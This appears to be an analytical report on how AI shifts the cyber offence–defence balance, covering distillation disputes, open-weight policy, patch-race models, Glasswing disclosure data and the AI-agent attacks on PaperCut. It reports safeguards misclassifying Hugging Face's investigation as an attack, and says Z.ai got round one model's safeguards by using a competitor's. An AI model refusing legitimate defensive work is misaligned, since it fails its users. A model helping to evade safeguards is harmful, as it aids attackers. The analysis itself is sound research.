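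These are one company's accusations against its competitors, based on records that outsiders can't inspect. The February report does explain some of the evidence, such as details of requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other American companies have made the same complaint, including OpenAI since early 2025, and Google published a report on distillation earlier in 2026.

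In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right that it is standard, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate. But their defence doesn't address Anthropic's objection to the false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys that it says the companies or their suppliers used to get access.

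It is unclear how much distillation has helped. Reuters quotes an American official who says Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, and two people familiar with the Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. Both could be right if distillation helped some abilities more than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than American models at writing exploits. That would make sense if the teacher models answered ordinary programming questions freely but refused to write exploits, leaving the student model few exploits to learn from.

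The link between distillation and cyberattacks is indirect. In these accounts, companies distilled models to improve general products, and some then published the weights, which attackers can download. None of the accounts describes an attacker distilling a model to break into something.

Z.ai came closest to distilling hacking skills directly. Anthropic says that before GLM-5.3's release, Z.ai's researchers turned public vulnerability records into hacking challenges and had another American company's best model solve them, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, they had first tried Fable but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training, while Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model for such work.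 If Anthropic's account is right, strong safeguards protected Fable, but Z.ai could get what it wanted from a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

### Should developers publish powerful models?

In July 2026, reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models started a public argument. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they accepted that open-weight models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway and that defenders need models of comparable ability. They also said that open models let more people find and repair vulnerabilities.

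Hugging Face, for example, had recently needed open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. Claude Opus and Fable had blocked its attempts to reverse engineer what the intruders had done, because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. AI companies could reduce this problem by vetting investigators in advance, but a victim can't wait for approval during an incident. If a well-known AI company couldn't get help from the best closed models when it needed it, Tarnbrook would have little hope of doing so.

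Open-weight models also let a company keep evidence of a break-in on its own computers, and no foreign government can switch the models off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them as one protection for countries that depend on American AI, but warn that political pressure could make them less secure than they seem.

Amodei replied to the letter a few days later. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals, because the ban would mainly restrict law-abiding companies. He called instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

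He doubted the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that giving everyone access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where an attacker might release a virus long before anyone could produce a vaccine. The argument is weaker for software, because developers can often issue a patch within days, although many users install it much later.

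Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which free ones undercut, while Nvidia sells chips to people who want to run their own. Neither side wants a general ban, but under Amodei's proposal somebody still has to make the difficult decision of whether to forbid publication when an open-weight model fails its test. A closed model that fails can be sold with stronger filters.

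Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for tests with vetted security partners, then published them. Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that a stricter tester would have objected to the release. But the US government can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and American restrictions alone would leave GLM-5.3 available to attackers everywhere. Amodei accepts that testing would have to include China to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Agreement on hacking would be harder because both governments use hacking for espionage.

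According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) is more pessimistic. The allies believe it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users, so organisations have to prepare for them. Lawfare largely agrees, because freely available models are already very useful for many parts of an attack. This view is right about the abilities GLM-5.3 has, but not yet about those that only Astra and its successors have shown, because restrictions can still delay their spread.

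A technical solution would be to publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular" training that might make open-weight models safer. Hacking will be one of the hardest abilities to separate, because writing an exploit uses much the same knowledge as ordinary programming, which is what most people download these models for.

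## Why might AI favour the attacker, or the defender?

Attackers and defenders can now search much the same software with models only a few months apart in ability. Finding more flaws doesn't by itself make anyone safer. As Mosk points out, a vulnerability is worth finding only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it, and a fix does nothing for a user who hasn't installed it. Users' safety depends on whether they install the fix before an attacker has a working exploit.

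Attackers and defenders first race to find a flaw. If attackers find it first, the result is a zero-day. If defenders find it first, a patch comes out, and attackers then try to derive an exploit from the patch before users install it. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits, but it does much less to speed up installation. Tarnbrook Freight, for example, waits until the first Monday of the month to install patches.

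### A small model of the race

The numbers in this model are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose there is one flaw in Tarnbrook's booking software. Attackers find it at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d*, where a rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10 per cent chance in any one year. If both search at random, the defender gets there first with probability *d*/(*a* + *d*). The maker then issues a patch at once. Attackers derive an exploit from it at a rate of *b* per year, while users take a time *T* to install it, so the chance that attackers fail in that time is e^(−*bT*). The defender has to win both races, so the chance that an exploit exists while systems are still open is

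1 − [*d*/(*a* + *d*)] × e^(−*bT*).

| | *a* | *d* | *b* | *T* | Chance of an exploit in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 37 days (0.1 year) | 39% |
| AI speeds up all three rates tenfold | 1 | 3 | 20 | 37 days | 90% |
| Installation also becomes ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 20 | Under 4 days | 39% |
| Only defenders search faster | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 37 days | 21% |
| Defenders search faster, and attackers turn patches into exploits faster | 0.1 | 3 | 20 | 37 days | 87% |

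At the starting point, defenders win the search 75 per cent of the time and the installation race 82 per cent of the time, so they win both 61 per cent of the time. When AI speeds up everything except installation, defenders still win 75 per cent of the searches, because both sides search faster. But they win only 14 per cent of the installation races, so the attackers' overall success rate rises from 39 to 90 per cent, entirely because the installation time, *T*, has not fallen.

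In the last row, defenders find the flaw thirty times faster than attackers but benefit little. Fast installation isn't enough either, because at the starting rates attackers would find the flaw first a quarter of the time even if *T* fell to zero. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more complex model, in which the expected number of exploits stays bounded only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching.

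The third row is also less reassuring than it looks, because the races come ten times as often. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) points out that when AI speeds up attack and defence equally, every kind of event happens more often, including exploitation.

### What the model leaves out

In practice, the maker doesn't issue a patch at once. Mosk cites research on zero-days which found that flaws stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detected an attack. Adding the mean delay would nearly double the 37 days in the example.

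The model also has a fixed *T*, although faster discovery can make it longer. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models repair as a queue that stays stable only if usable reports arrive more slowly than the team can deal with them. Suppose a team can fix 10 flaws a month and receives 8 reports. If AI triples the reports to 24, the backlog grows by 14 a month and reaches 84 after half a year, which is more than eight months' work. Faghani adds that an overloaded team gets worse at picking out the dangerous flaws.

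An exploit doesn't always lead to a successful attack, because the target may have other defences and some attackers hold back for reasons unrelated to ability. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* gives fear of retaliation as an example, and argues that automating one capability need not greatly increase the number of successful attacks. The 90 per cent figure therefore isn't a forecast of how many systems attackers will break into.

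The formula's most important omission is how long systems stay exposed, since it counts only whether an exploit ever exists while they are open. An attacker who finds a flaw first can use it until defenders find it too and users install the fix, which takes an average of 3.4 years at the starting rates and about five months at the faster ones. Averaged over all flaws, including those that attackers never get to use, the period of exposure falls from about ten months to just under two, even though the chance of some exposure rises from 39 to 90 per cent. (This assumes that the attacker's activity doesn't give the flaw away.) The faster rates would hurt a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years, but would greatly help a criminal who needs only a short opening, like the CAIRN user who attacked 1,200 websites in about three weeks.

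### The case for the attacker

An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to close them all. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes security as having favoured attackers until now because the places to attack in a program like the Firefox browser, though finite, were too many to defend thoroughly with the available tools. Even after Mozilla had worked on Firefox's security for years, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that the company fixed in a single release.

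Attackers also choose whom to strike, when, and for what purpose. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists these choices among attackers' advantages, along with defenders' bureaucracy and need for reliability. The need for reliability is easy to underrate. An attacker whose agent's exploit fails loses a few dollars and tries again, but a failed update would stop Tarnbrook from taking bookings. A sensible IT manager therefore tests the update first, which adds to *T*.

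Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a critique of the European Union's rules on product security, cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their public descriptions, but only 7 per cent without them. Models have improved greatly at both tasks since then, but the gap explains why *b* can be so much higher than *a*. AI is also speeding up a trend that was well under way before capable agents arrived. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to an exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to about five in 2023.

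Many systems stay unpatched for reasons that no model can fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) recounts two cases from 2017. The WannaCry ransomware struck hundreds of thousands of Windows computers about two months after Microsoft had issued a patch, and caused more than $4 billion in losses. At Equifax, an American credit agency, staff began installing an urgent patch as soon as the warning came and thought they had finished within days. But they had missed one web application in an old part of the network, and attackers used it to take records on about 148 million Americans. In a case like this, *T* depends on whether staff know which systems they have, and an audit years earlier had told Equifax to automate its patching and keep a proper inventory.

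Besides replacing scarce human hackers, agents may make the police less of a deterrent. Murphy and Stone point out that investigators identify attackers partly by their working hours, reused tools and other human habits, which an agent need not share. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, likewise conclude that the short-term effect favours attackers, mainly because attacking costs much less than defending. However, they think the same technology may eventually give far more people access to good defence.

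### The case for the defender

One way in gets an attacker only as far as the clerk's computer. The remaining steps of the intrusion must also succeed, and the defender may need to notice only one of them. Defenders own the network, so they can record what happens on it, plant decoys, and require extra approval for sensitive actions. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a report from the American research centre CSET, gives this ability to slow and obstruct attackers as one reason defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, if AI can reliably do the work that now overwhelms defenders. It also warns that the advantage is far from guaranteed.

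Network monitoring works well at present because attacks by AI models are still easy to notice, but it may work less well later. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which detection loses value as attackers improve, so defenders have to keep updating it, while removing a dangerous function protects against attackers of any ability. The model's numbers are only illustrative, but the distinction is sound. For example, an alarm tuned to this year's agents may miss next year's, whereas an assistant that can't send email can't leak the customer list by email, however clever the attacker is.

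Defenders also have the program's source code (its human-readable form), design documents and tests. This advantage is smaller than it used to be. Happe and colleagues note that models can already reverse engineer closed software, and with open-source software the attacker has the same code from the start.

Defenders gain more from being able to test software before release. If a developer finds and fixes a flaw at that stage, attackers have no patch to study and users have no update to install. Google's AI, for example, found a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the developers fixed it before release. Attackers have no equivalent advantage, because they can't exploit software that isn't in use yet.

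### Can defenders use up the flaws?

Mozilla makes the most optimistic claim for defenders, that software's "defects are finite" and that it will soon be possible to find them all. It reasons that attackers used to benefit from the gap between what machines could find and what people could find. A state could pay an expert to spend months on one flaw that no automated tool would catch, while the defender could not afford months of expert time for every part of the program. If a model can find anything the expert could, all discoveries become cheap and the attacker loses this edge. Mozilla says it has seen no type of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

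Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, had worked out what should happen on the way there. They asked who benefits if attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, each at random. The defender has found a given flaw with probability *D*/*N*, so the attacker can expect to hold

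*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

flaws that the defender doesn't know about. For a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws found by each side | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws known only to the attacker | 9 | 19 | 25 | 19 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more effort by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, further effort leaves fewer that only the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the same pattern holds for armies. A wall along half a border does little to stop an invader who can walk round it, so the second half of the wall adds much more protection than the first.

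If this is right, AI should help attackers first and defenders later. But nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so nobody can be sure which column of the table it belongs in. A heavily searched browser may belong in a column well to the right, while Tarnbrook's booking software almost certainly belongs at the far left.

A more serious limitation is that the model counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. That is nearly true for a browser that updates itself, but not for software that users update slowly. If the maker of such software finds all 100 flaws and issues 100 patches, each patch gives attackers a clue to a flaw that remains in copies not yet updated. Reaching the right-hand column therefore helps only those who install the patches quickly.

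Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws, although developers do so all the time. In Faghani's model, the stock of flaws shrinks only while people find or remove them faster than developers introduce them. If developers add 100 a year and someone finds each existing flaw at a combined rate of 0.4 a year, as at the start of the race model, the stock settles at 250. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the stock settles at 25 but never reaches zero.

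But in both cases 100 flaws a year still come to light, and each one starts a race between attackers and defenders. Attackers would get an exploit in time for 39 of them at the old speeds and for 90 at the new ones. If testing before release caught 80 of the 100, only 20 would reach users, and attackers would get an exploit in time for 18, fewer than the 39 before AI. Preventing new flaws from reaching users may be worth more to defenders than removing old ones.

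There is no sign yet that the stock of undiscovered flaws is running out in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities per release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 between versions 6.9 and 7.2. The rise could mean that developers have only begun to clear a large stock of old flaws, or that new flaws are arriving faster. Mozilla admits that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and their flaws may become harder to find just as quickly as models get better at finding them.

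### Do both sides find the same flaws?

Fixing a flaw is more likely to disarm an attacker if different parties often find the same flaws. How often they do became a prominent question in the debate over whether American intelligence agencies should report the vulnerabilities they discover or keep them. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, said the answer depended on whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every fix deprives someone of a flaw they could have used, perhaps a foreign government that already had it. If they are plentiful, as he thought likely, the United States and China will mostly find different flaws, so fixing one country's set does little about the other's.

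Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) argued that if an attacker is unlikely ever to find the flaw that a defender has just found, the defender's work hardly reduces the attacker's supply of flaws. Ozment replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* with data from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He found that people were discovering fewer flaws in it over time, as would be expected if the number of flaws is limited. A larger data set later showed that the decline had started later and was slower than he first estimated. Ozment also found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently do discover the same flaws.

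Two studies in 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw. RAND found that outsiders discovered only 5.7 per cent of a set of zero-days within a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma*. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for its Android phone software. The starting value of *a* in the race model, which gives attackers a 9.5 per cent chance of finding the flaw within a year, falls between the two overall rates. The true rates were probably somewhat higher, because spies don't report the flaws they find, so researchers can't count those duplicates.

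Language models seem to have made it much more common for different people to find the same flaw, at least in popular open-source software. In an April 2026 mailing-list discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the Linux kernel developer Greg KH (2026) said that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to fix it. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, added that perhaps a third of its valid security bugs were now reported more than once. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*.

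At the Pwn2Own hacking contest that May, for example, the organisers turned away a researcher who had a way to break into Firefox. The researcher then reported the flaw to Mozilla. Security Point Break (2026) recounts that Mozilla's fix also ruined other contestants' Firefox entries.

However, separate AI searches don't always find the same flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave other models the exact files containing six flaws that they linked to Mythos Preview. With three tries at each flaw, GPT-5.5 found the intended one in 5 of 18 attempts, and the open-weight Kimi K2 never did. The models often settled early on something else in the file that looked suspicious. Anthropic's own search had used many more attempts, so a patient attacker would do better. Project Glasswing's public record also lists only two duplicates, according to VulnCheck,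 but fewer than a tenth of its findings had reached the software's maintainers, who can't identify duplicates of unreported flaws.

The most likely explanation for the mixed evidence is that people find the same flaws when they use similar models to search the same famous programs, but that the overlap is much lower for difficult flaws and obscure code. All the duplicates above come from people who reported what they found. It's reasonable to assume that attackers with the same models find many of the same flaws, but nobody has measured this.

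A high overlap helps defenders in one way, because each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker has found or would soon have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to have this effect. A high overlap also makes a head start more valuable. If Glasswing's partners find the same flaws that attackers will find a few months later with an open-weight model, they will be fixing the flaws that most need it.

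The same overlap makes secrecy less useful. Software makers usually keep a flaw quiet until a patch is ready, and Anthropic describes a convention of waiting about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can update. One participant in the mailing-list discussion argued that any flaw found by a language model should be treated as already public. But Bagnall argued that models make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone who ships the affected software releases the patch at the same time.

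### One balance or many?

Most of this debate asks whether AI will tip "the balance" between attack and defence, but Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of *a* balance, which depends on who is attacking whom and for what. Murphy and Stone go further and argue that the idea doesn't fit most companies, because it assumes a defender who notices rising risk and spends more in response, as Google does. The organisations they call "trailing-edge" rely on old software, have few security staff, and typically invest only after an attack. A government survey they cite found that only 32 per cent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication.

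In the race model, the same change can affect organisations differently. The three organisations in this table face the same flaw, patch and attackers, and differ only in installation time.

| Who installs the patch | *T* | Chance before AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large cloud company | 1 day | 25% | 29% |
| Tarnbrook Freight | 37 days | 39% | 90% |
| A firm with a forgotten server | 1 year | 90% | Nearly 100% |

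The three rows differ too much for an average to describe any of them. AI barely changes the cloud company's chances but changes Tarnbrook's enormously. The firm with the forgotten server was nearly always open to attack anyway, and had survived because it was too obscure for a skilled hacker to bother with. Murphy and Stone think many firms have survived this way.

Access to models varies, as does installation time. Glasswing began with a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and companies in China and Russia could not join. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards.

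Organisations still can't be judged entirely one by one, because they share software and suppliers. A bank may install patches within a day and still lose customers' data through a supplier that takes a year. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, argued that attackers had held the advantage across the whole system for decades, and that reversing it would take improvements that work at scale across the internet. He wrote this days after the discovery of Log4Shell, a flaw in a small open-source component that many companies used, often without knowing it.

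## What do the data show about the race since 2025?

Thirteen companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview have since disclosed far more flaws in their products, and attackers don't seem to have exploited the extra ones. Across all software, though, attackers exploited about 70 per cent more flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025. Neither finding measures how much damage anyone suffered.

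### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Partners were to use the model on their own products and on open-source software. Anthropic (2026) named itself and eleven others as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 organisations it did not name, and promised up to $100 million worth of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

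IBM joined Project Glasswing in May. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then, the partners had counted more than 10,000 serious flaws. Chinese and Russian companies were excluded, so Mosk could compare the partners with them.

### What Mosk compared

A published flaw normally gets a CVE number, the standard identifier security companies use, and a public record of the product it affects. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 flaws listed only in China's national database, and matched them to the firms whose products they affect. He used CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues of known attacks to see which flaws attackers had exploited.

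His Glasswing firms are the twelve launch partners and IBM. He compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and router makers such as Tenda. The Chinese firms make similar products and could use Chinese AI models, so the comparison shows what Mythos Preview added over weaker AI tools, not over having no AI.

Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month on average, far more than most Chinese firms, so Mosk compared growth rates. Suppose a Glasswing firm goes from 30 flaws a month to 72, while a Chinese firm goes from 5 to 6. The first number has grown 2.4 times and the second 1.2 times, so the method credits access to the model with 2.4 ÷ 1.2 = 2, a doubling. In simplified form, Mosk's equation is

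log(1 + flaws) = the firm's usual level + the month's usual level + *β* × access.

He estimated *β* at 0.784 over the six months before and after the launch. This means access raised disclosures by about 120 per cent (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19), or about 36 more flaws per firm each month.

The actual average rose much more, from 29 to 116. Most of that rise came from Microsoft and Google, which Mosk's main method weights the same as every other firm. Under a second method, which gives more weight to firms with many flaws, the increase was roughly threefold.

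### How solid is the increase?

Mosk repeated the comparison in several ways.

| Version | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | +120% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | +120% |
| Allowing for the Glasswing firms' own growth trend | +100% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name | +90% |
| Separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 | +60% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
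| A pretend launch one year earlier | −3% |

The pretend launch would have shown an effect if the gap between the Glasswing and Chinese firms had already been widening. Leaving out any single Glasswing firm also barely changes the main estimate. The nine Russian firms have only ten flaws among them, so they add almost nothing.

There are reasons to be cautious about the estimates of 60 and 40 per cent. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public in February 2026, and Chinese firms couldn't use Opus either, so the main estimate for Mythos Preview may include some of what Opus found. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms, which include Oracle, Adobe and Intel, covers only the first two months of the programme and is less certain statistically. Some of those firms may also have been among the unnamed organisations to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, in which case the comparison understates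 the model's effect.

There is little sign that Chinese law distorted the results. Since 2021, companies there have had to report flaws to the government within two days. If officials had told firms to publish less after the launch, the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. But known flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193, and outside researchers, who don't need the maker's permission to publish, accounted for about the same share as before.

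High-impact flaws increased the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Flaws that require an understanding of what the software is supposed to do increased about as much as flaws that crash a program, which are the easiest for AI to find.

The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months didn't change, so the companies weren't just clearing out old reports. Credited discoveries by the companies' own security teams rose from about 4 per company each month to 32.

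### What happened to outside researchers

Large software companies pay outsiders who report flaws to them. Mosk followed 7,237 such researchers, none of whom could use Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it, compared with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

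This could benefit users of software that no Glasswing partner was searching, but the change per person is small. Researchers who had mostly worked on Glasswing code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years, and some of the decline may have begun before the launch. Newcomers more than made up for this decline, since total outside reports credited in Glasswing firms' products roughly tripled.

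### Did repairs keep up?

Mosk checked whether a surge in discovered flaws had slowed patching, using data from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers and notes when a fix comes out. The Glasswing firms fixed these flaws at least about as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributors also kept up, taking a median of one day to ship a fix for a newly published flaw in a Glasswing product.

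These records cover only flaws that somebody fixed and published. The main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the thirteen firms. At that rate, 10,000 flaws would take 21 months to publish. Even at the actual increase of about 1,100 a month, they would take nine months. Some of the 10,000 belong to other partners, and companies may fix some without publishing them, but a long queue of known flaws could still be missing from these data.

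### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to the Chinese firms, this share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, while the number of exploited flaws did not change.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit within a month can fall without any attacks being prevented. The thirteen firms used to disclose about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 5 of them within a month. If disclosures rise to 830 and attackers still exploit 5, the share drops from about 1.3 to 0.6 per cent. The rise in disclosures accounts for most of the fall that Mosk measured.

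Attackers apparently weren't using the flaws that Mythos Preview added. Removing them may prevent future attacks, but only a fall in the number of zero-days would show that it had. Mosk found no such fall, but thinks one could take time to appear because, before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer.

The result is more reassuring about the risks of disclosure. Attacks didn't visibly increase, even though attackers could compare each extra patch with the old version to find the flaw, and the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws, though agents could change this by reducing the resources each attack takes.

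Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established". Attacks on Chinese products usually come to light late, a median of 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms. When measured over three months instead of one, the fall relative to Chinese firms could be chance. The comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms found no change in the number of exploited flaws, but it covers only flaws published through May. It rules out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise.

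The study has wider limits. Anthropic chose the firms, which are among the richest software makers in the world. The maker of Tarnbrook Freight's booking software might not have managed the same increase or fixed its flaws as fast. Most of the study period also came before the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which gave attackers a comparable model for writing exploits. Finally, Mosk could see when a company issued a patch but not when its customers installed it, and the installation date matters most in the model of the race.

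### What Google counted

Google's threat analysts looked at all software makers from January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) report the main figures, which Google published on 30 September.

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
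|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws, total | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws, monthly average | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days, monthly average | 8 | 11 |

The September figures show that disclosures slightly more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Average exploitation was about 70 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2025. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) repeats a later summary in which both "nearly doubled" between January and August, but the 70 per cent figure for exploitation does not compare those months.

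A few companies account for much of the growth in disclosures. By Mosk's count, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together averaged nearly 2,000 flaws a month between June and September, ten times as many as before Glasswing launched. Their increase equals about 30 per cent of the rise in Google's total. The total also depends on how people number flaws. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* mentions about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel, among which Google saw no exploited zero-day. The count also misses some of what AI finds, because cloud companies often repair flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number, as ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) points out.

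The rise in zero-days depends heavily on August, when there were 22, and one month is too little to establish a trend. Without August, the monthly average for 2026 would be between 9 and 10, not much above 2025's average of 8. Google warns that a single campaign or a big release of patches can move such small numbers, and attackers sometimes use several zero-days together.

N-days grew faster than zero-days, from about 3 exploited a month in 2025 to about 7 in 2026 (all exploited flaws minus zero-days). One would expect such a rise if attackers were using AI to turn patches into exploits. Google thinks it possible that they did, but its counts can't show whether AI wrote any particular exploit.

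Google also found that half of the flaws whose discovery it attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. It thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI at important systems. In one case, an AI agent from the security company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups did so within a week. Attackers therefore sometimes use what defenders' AI finds, although Mosk saw no general increase at the Glasswing firms.

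### Can both be right?

Mosk found no increase in exploited flaws and Google found a large one, but they were mostly counting different things. Only 12 per cent of the CVEs in Mosk's data affect a Glasswing firm. His comparison of exploited flaws also stops at those published in May, so it leaves out August's 22 zero-days.

The zero-day counts are fairly consistent. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days in 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google*, 25 of these were in Microsoft's products, 11 in Google's and 8 in Apple's, or almost four a month combined. Mosk's figure for all thirteen Glasswing firms is also about four a month. If the Glasswing firms' figure stayed at four in 2026 while the total rose from 8 to 11 a month, zero-days in everyone else's products rose from about 4 a month to 7.

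That would suggest the extra attacks fell on companies without a head start. But this inference combines two sets of records with different rules, and Mosk's test could have missed a moderate rise at the Glasswing firms. VulnCheck's catalogue, one of the two he used, lists 884 flaws as exploited in 2025, seven times Google's count. Any count of exploited vulnerabilities depends on who collects the data and what they accept as evidence.

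### From disclosure to attack

Two cases from the second half of 2026 show how little time defenders can have. One involved PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing, and the other involved PHP, the programming language behind around 70 per cent of websites.

| | PaperCut | PHP |
|---|---|---|
| First known attack or attempt | Before 27 August | 17 October |
| Flaws become public | 27 August | 20 October |
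| First patches | 28 August | 21 October |
| What followed | AI agents break into their first victim on 31 August | First confirmed successful attack by 26 October |

Attackers were already exploiting two zero-days in PaperCut when its maker warned customers. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026), the maker issued patches the next day and a second set hours later. But 47 per cent of the roughly 2,500 installations tracked by the security company Huntress were too old to install either set. Researchers also found ways to bypass the patches.

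Xakep's *Хакер использовал сотни ИИ-агентов для атак на PaperCut* (2026) describes how AI then helped another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, study the patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut, build a test network and write exploits. Hundreds of agents, running a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex software, then searched for servers and attacked them. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a victim's server in under four hours. At one point the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

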